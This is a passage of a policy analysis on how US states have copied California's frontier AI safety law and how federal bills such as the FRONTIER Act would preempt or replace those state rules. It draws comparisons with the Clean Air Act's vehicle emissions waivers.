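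The Illinois law shows that a follower's law is not necessarily an independent backup. A developer can satisfy the whole act by complying with a federal standard that the state has approved, provided that standard also requires comparable audits. California and New York offer a similar option only for incident reporting, so a federal standard could replace more of Illinois's law than of theirs.

### The party pattern so far

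Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all four states when they enacted these laws. In that respect, the laws resemble the later adoptions of California's car standards, though the votes were less uniform. Two Democrats sponsored SB 53, and the California Senate gave it final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Democrats held about three quarters of the seats, so the vote could have been close to party-line.

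The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. Democrats held 40 of the 59 seats, so at least twelve Republicans must have voted for it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, and the Senate Republican caucus later described the law in neutral terms in *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Connecticut's bill also had support from both parties, according to Mondaq's *Bipartisan Support for AI Regulation in Connecticut*, but most of the bill concerned other subjects, such as chatbots and children's safety, so the votes are weak evidence of support for frontier AI rules.

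Illinois is also the only one of the four states that never adopted California's car standards. This is some evidence that a California AI law can spread beyond the states that usually follow California, though it is not yet evidence that such a law can spread to a state run by Republicans.

Four states are too few to separate the effect of party from other explanations. OpenAI deliberately focused on large states, and California, New York and Illinois are among the largest that Democrats control. Texas and Florida are larger than New York, but neither had enacted such a law by July 2026. The Michigan and Utah bills do show some support for the idea in Republican-led chambers. One law enacted under a Republican governor would be better evidence than several more from Democratic states.

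## What federal AI bills would leave to the states

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law limiting what states may require of frontier AI developers, though several bills would. The main one, the FRONTIER Act, would let only the federal government set rules on safety plans, outside audits and incident reports, but state attorneys general could help enforce them. None of the bills copies the arrangement for cars, in which one state may write its own rule and others may adopt it. A similar arrangement for AI would leave states more room to regulate than the FRONTIER Act would, but less than they have now.

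### Four ways to divide authority

| Design | What a state may do | Effect on copying between states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Enforce no rules of the banned kind, even where no federal rule exists | Stops it | The ban in the 2025 budget bill |
| Federal ceiling | Add nothing to the federal rules on the subjects they cover | Stops it for those subjects | The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act |
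| Federal floor | Pass stricter rules than the federal ones | Continues, but only stricter laws add much | Clean Air Act limits for factories |
| Waiver with opt-in | One state may write its own rules with federal permission, and others may copy them exactly | Continues while the permission lasts | Clean Air Act standards for new cars |

A moratorium and a ceiling restrict state legislatures in much the same way, but under a ceiling residents at least get the federal rules. A floor would leave legislatures free to pass stricter rules, but if the floor contained everything in California's SB 53, copying that law would achieve even less than it does now.

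### The 2025 moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that made AI easier to use. Supporters offered to shorten the ban to five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

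Budget bills of this kind can't be filibustered, so the moratorium needed only a simple majority. Less than six weeks earlier, the same Senate had canceled California's car waiver by a simple majority. Fewer senators oppose all preemption than the 99 to 1 vote suggests, since Republicans have kept proposing narrower versions, but the vote shows how little support there was for blocking state laws without replacing them with federal rules.

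The White House next tried to put the ban into a defense bill. When that failed, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to go after states with their own AI laws, as Trahan (2026) recounts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, is a lead sponsor of the later bills.

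An executive order cannot by itself preempt a state law. The Justice Department has to sue and persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. SB 53 took effect the month after the order and was still in force a year later. The order may discourage legislators who don't want a lawsuit, but it gives the administration nothing like EPA's power to refuse a waiver.

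The administration has also asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes the White House framework, which treats development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over their own use of AI.

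### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal government would adopt most of what California, New York and Illinois had required and add a licensing system for auditors. In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

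The sponsors and their critics disagreed about how much that phrase covered. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier AI laws and wholly or partly preempt two other California laws: AB 2013, which makes developers summarize their training data, and SB 942, on watermarks. Bullock, who works on frontier AI at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that courts would read the clause more broadly.

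Bullock's argument starts from how courts have treated similar clauses. No existing preemption law uses the words "specifically regulating", which are narrower than "relating to", the phrase in the Clean Air Act's ban on state car standards. But courts usually judge a state law by what it does rather than how it is worded. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may regulate. The Court had applied the same reasoning in 2004 to the Los Angeles rule on buying cleaner fleet vehicles.

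The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. If a company could comply with a state rule on chatbots for children only by retraining its model, a court might treat the rule as one on development, even if it regulated only the companies that offer the chatbots. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might preempt chatbot laws such as Idaho's.

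Bullock worried more about future laws, because the state frontier AI laws were meant as a foundation and their successors in 2027, 2028 and 2029 might be much stronger as the risks became harder to deny. A three-year ban would block those successors. It would also delay duties that states have already enacted. If the draft had become law in January 2027, Illinois could not have enforced its audit requirement until January 2030, two years after it was due to start.

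Trahan's office defended the three-year limit on the ban as a way to make Congress revisit the issue. The limit also protects states in a way the car program does not, because their powers would return without a waiver. But Congress could extend the ban before it expired, and companies used to a single federal rule would have good reason to ask for an extension.

Neither party united behind the draft. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A group of House Democrats working on AI called the draft inadequate.

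### The FRONTIER Act's narrower ceiling

Seven weeks later, in July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier AI parts of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They narrowed the subjects on which states would lose power but dropped the three-year limit.

Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and reports of safety incidents. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

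The wording of the two proposals suggests that they would treat state rules quite differently:

| State rule | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Preempted for three years | Preempted |
| New York's 72-hour incident deadline | Preempted for three years | Preempted |
| Illinois's annual audit | Preempted for three years | Preempted |
| Whistleblower protections for frontier developers' staff | Unclear | Probably kept |
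| Ownership filings in New York and Illinois | Unclear | Probably kept |
| California's training-data summaries | Preempted for three years | Probably kept |
| A ban on releasing dangerous models, as in New York's original bill | Probably preempted for three years | Possibly allowed |

Section 9 does not mention release bans (last row), and a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A state could therefore argue that the FRONTIER Act stops it from asking a company for a safety plan but not from prohibiting the release of a model. A state that tried this would risk a court finding that the ban conflicted with the federal system as a whole.

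The bill also does not define "new." The word might mean duties that states create after the bill becomes law, which would spare SB 53. It might instead mean duties beyond those in the federal bill, which would let a state keep an exact copy of the federal rules. Neither reading fits the sponsors' statement that the clause is aimed at the existing state laws. Naming those laws in the bill would resolve the ambiguity.

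Section 9 also protects more companies than the federal rules would cover. It applies to anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but the bill would require a published safety framework only from developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Suppose a company earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development, including one model above the computing threshold. Under SB 53 it must publish a framework because its revenue exceeds $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act it would not have to, and California could no longer require one, though the company would still have to report on new models and safety incidents. But the federal requirement would cover a start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending, which SB 53 does not require to publish a framework.

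### What states would get in return

For the largest companies, the FRONTIER Act would be considerably stricter than any state law. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a federally licensed evaluator to judge continually whether their precautions were adequate, while Illinois's auditors only have to check whether a company follows its own plan. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Violating such an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

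Ordinary violations would cost up to $1 million each, and each day would count as a new violation. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. That is ten times the combined maximum under the three state laws if each state treated the failure as a single first violation.

Each state attorney general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue for penalties under the federal law. An attorney general in Texas or Florida, for example, could do this without the legislature passing a law first. Much of what a state adds by copying SB 53 is another enforcer, so the bill might add enforcers faster than copying has.

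But the federal Attorney General could limit this role by suing. While a federal case was pending, no state could sue the same company over the same violation, and a state case already under way would have to stop. If the federal case was dismissed without a binding decision on the merits, the state could resume its case. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file its own case and settle it for a small penalty.

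Bullock's best argument for federal rules is that a federal agency could have more capacity to oversee companies than states do. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for audits. Auditors may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and remove those that fell short. It could also set stricter requirements for the frameworks companies publish. Bullock describes xAI's framework as cursory, but California can do little about such a framework as long as it covers the topics SB 53 lists.

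This supports a strong federal law, but not necessarily an immediate ceiling on state rules. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the market for federal auditors would take years to develop, while states would lose their powers at once. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days just to write the licensing rules. If Congress enacted it in early 2027, states could lose the frameworks already in force and the audits due in Illinois in 2028 before the federal replacements worked.

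*What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, includes a proposal by AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, to keep state laws until their federal replacements are ready. That would answer Carson's objection about timing and add little burden for the companies, which already have to comply with California's law. It would not answer his objection that the FRONTIER Act permanently limits what states can do. Obernolte replies that a uniform standard prevents a patchwork of state rules (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). However, the three current laws mostly match, so there is little patchwork yet.

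Bullock called the June draft harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. After the July revision, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but still saw flaws in it.

### Where the bills stand after the midterms

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees on July 23. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that a month later one of the Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models. If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

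Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they could hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Hashim predicted that a stronger bill with narrower preemption would pass within months, since Democrats would need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster.

The president is a bigger obstacle. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even on Hashim's highest figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted. They could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Londono (2026) argues in *The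 New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a blog post from the libertarian Cato Institute, that the veto makes light regulation the realistic option.

The threat of a veto protects states' existing laws from a Democratic bill that would trade them away, but it also gives Trump leverage to demand broad preemption in exchange for signing a bill. States that want to keep their laws may therefore do better if Congress does not agree on a bill at all.

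House Democrats' plans of November 2026 would preserve stronger state laws, making the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum. Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. On December 1 she was still revising the bill. She wanted evaluators to work inside the largest companies, developers to report near misses, and the government to have the power to order specific corrections. States could add to all of these provisions if the federal rules were a minimum. If Congress only shortened the list of preempted subjects, states still could not go beyond the federal rules on the subjects left on the list.

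### What the Clean Air Act comparison leaves out

People on different sides of the preemption debate cite the Clean Air Act as a model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes it as a baseline that states may exceed. Trahan's office supported the June draft by comparing the draft's joint enforcement system to the Act's "cooperative federalism."

Federal limits under the Clean Air Act are a baseline for factories and power plants, because Section 116 lets any state set stricter limits of its own. The baseline description is wrong for new vehicles, since only California may write its own standard for them.

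Frontier AI companies, like carmakers, sell the same product across the country. A power plant stays in one place, so a strict limit in one state does not force its owner to redesign a plant in another. But a national market is only a reason to prevent states from requiring conflicting designs. Companies can usually comply with publication, reporting and audit rules without building a different model for each state.

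The comparison by Trahan's office is accurate on enforcement but incomplete on who writes the rules. Under the Clean Air Act, states write their own plans for meeting federal air limits. Under the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, they could only enforce rules that federal officials wrote. The term "opt in" also differs in meaning. A state opts into California's standards instead of the federal ones under Section 177, while an attorney general would opt into helping enforce the federal rules under the FRONTIER Act.

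### Whether AI should have its own section 177

An AI version of the vehicle emissions system would begin with a federal ban on state frontier AI rules. One state, presumably California, could apply to the Commerce Department for a waiver. Other states could then copy its rules word for word, so a developer would face at most two sets of rules.

That limit would matter more if states kept adding duties. Suppose ten states each required an annual audit under their own standards. A developer might have to pay for ten audits of much the same documents, and its safety staff would spend their time answering auditors. Under a provision like section 177, it would need at most two sets of audits. California could also still try rules that Congress was not ready for. In this respect the design is better for states than the FRONTIER Act, which would let no state test a new kind of disclosure or audit.

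California has some claim to this role. Bullock notes that the June draft took parts of its transparency rules almost verbatim from SB 53. But the record on audits doesn't support relying on a single laboratory. Illinois passed an audit requirement after California had dropped one, and the sponsors of the June draft then named Illinois's bill among the laws they wanted to make national. If Illinois could only have copied California, no state would have enacted an audit rule for Congress to build on. An identicality requirement would prevent follower states from adding new duties, which is the most useful thing they can do on AI.

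Copying the waiver criteria into a federal AI law would also make California's AI rules vulnerable. Smog gives the state a special need for its own car standards, but it has no comparable local problem with AI. Although many frontier developers are based there, an AI-enabled cyberattack could as easily hit Ohio. A federal official who disliked California's AI rules could cite the lack of a special need to refuse a waiver, as EPA did over greenhouse gases in 2008. That refusal would also stop every state that had copied the rules from enforcing them.

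Requiring a waiver would also make SB 53 easier for Congress to block. Under current law, opponents generally need 60 Senate votes to preempt it, unless they can fit preemption into a budget bill. If SB 53 depended on a waiver, 51 votes might be enough to cancel the waiver, as happened with ACC II.

Congress could improve on this design by exempting California's law by name, so that it needed no agency waiver, or by giving the same status to every state that already had a frontier AI law. It could also let follower states add audits or shorter deadlines, as long as a company could meet them without violating another state's rules. These changes would allow laws like Illinois's, but companies would lose the guarantee of facing only two sets of rules, which makes the design attractive to them.
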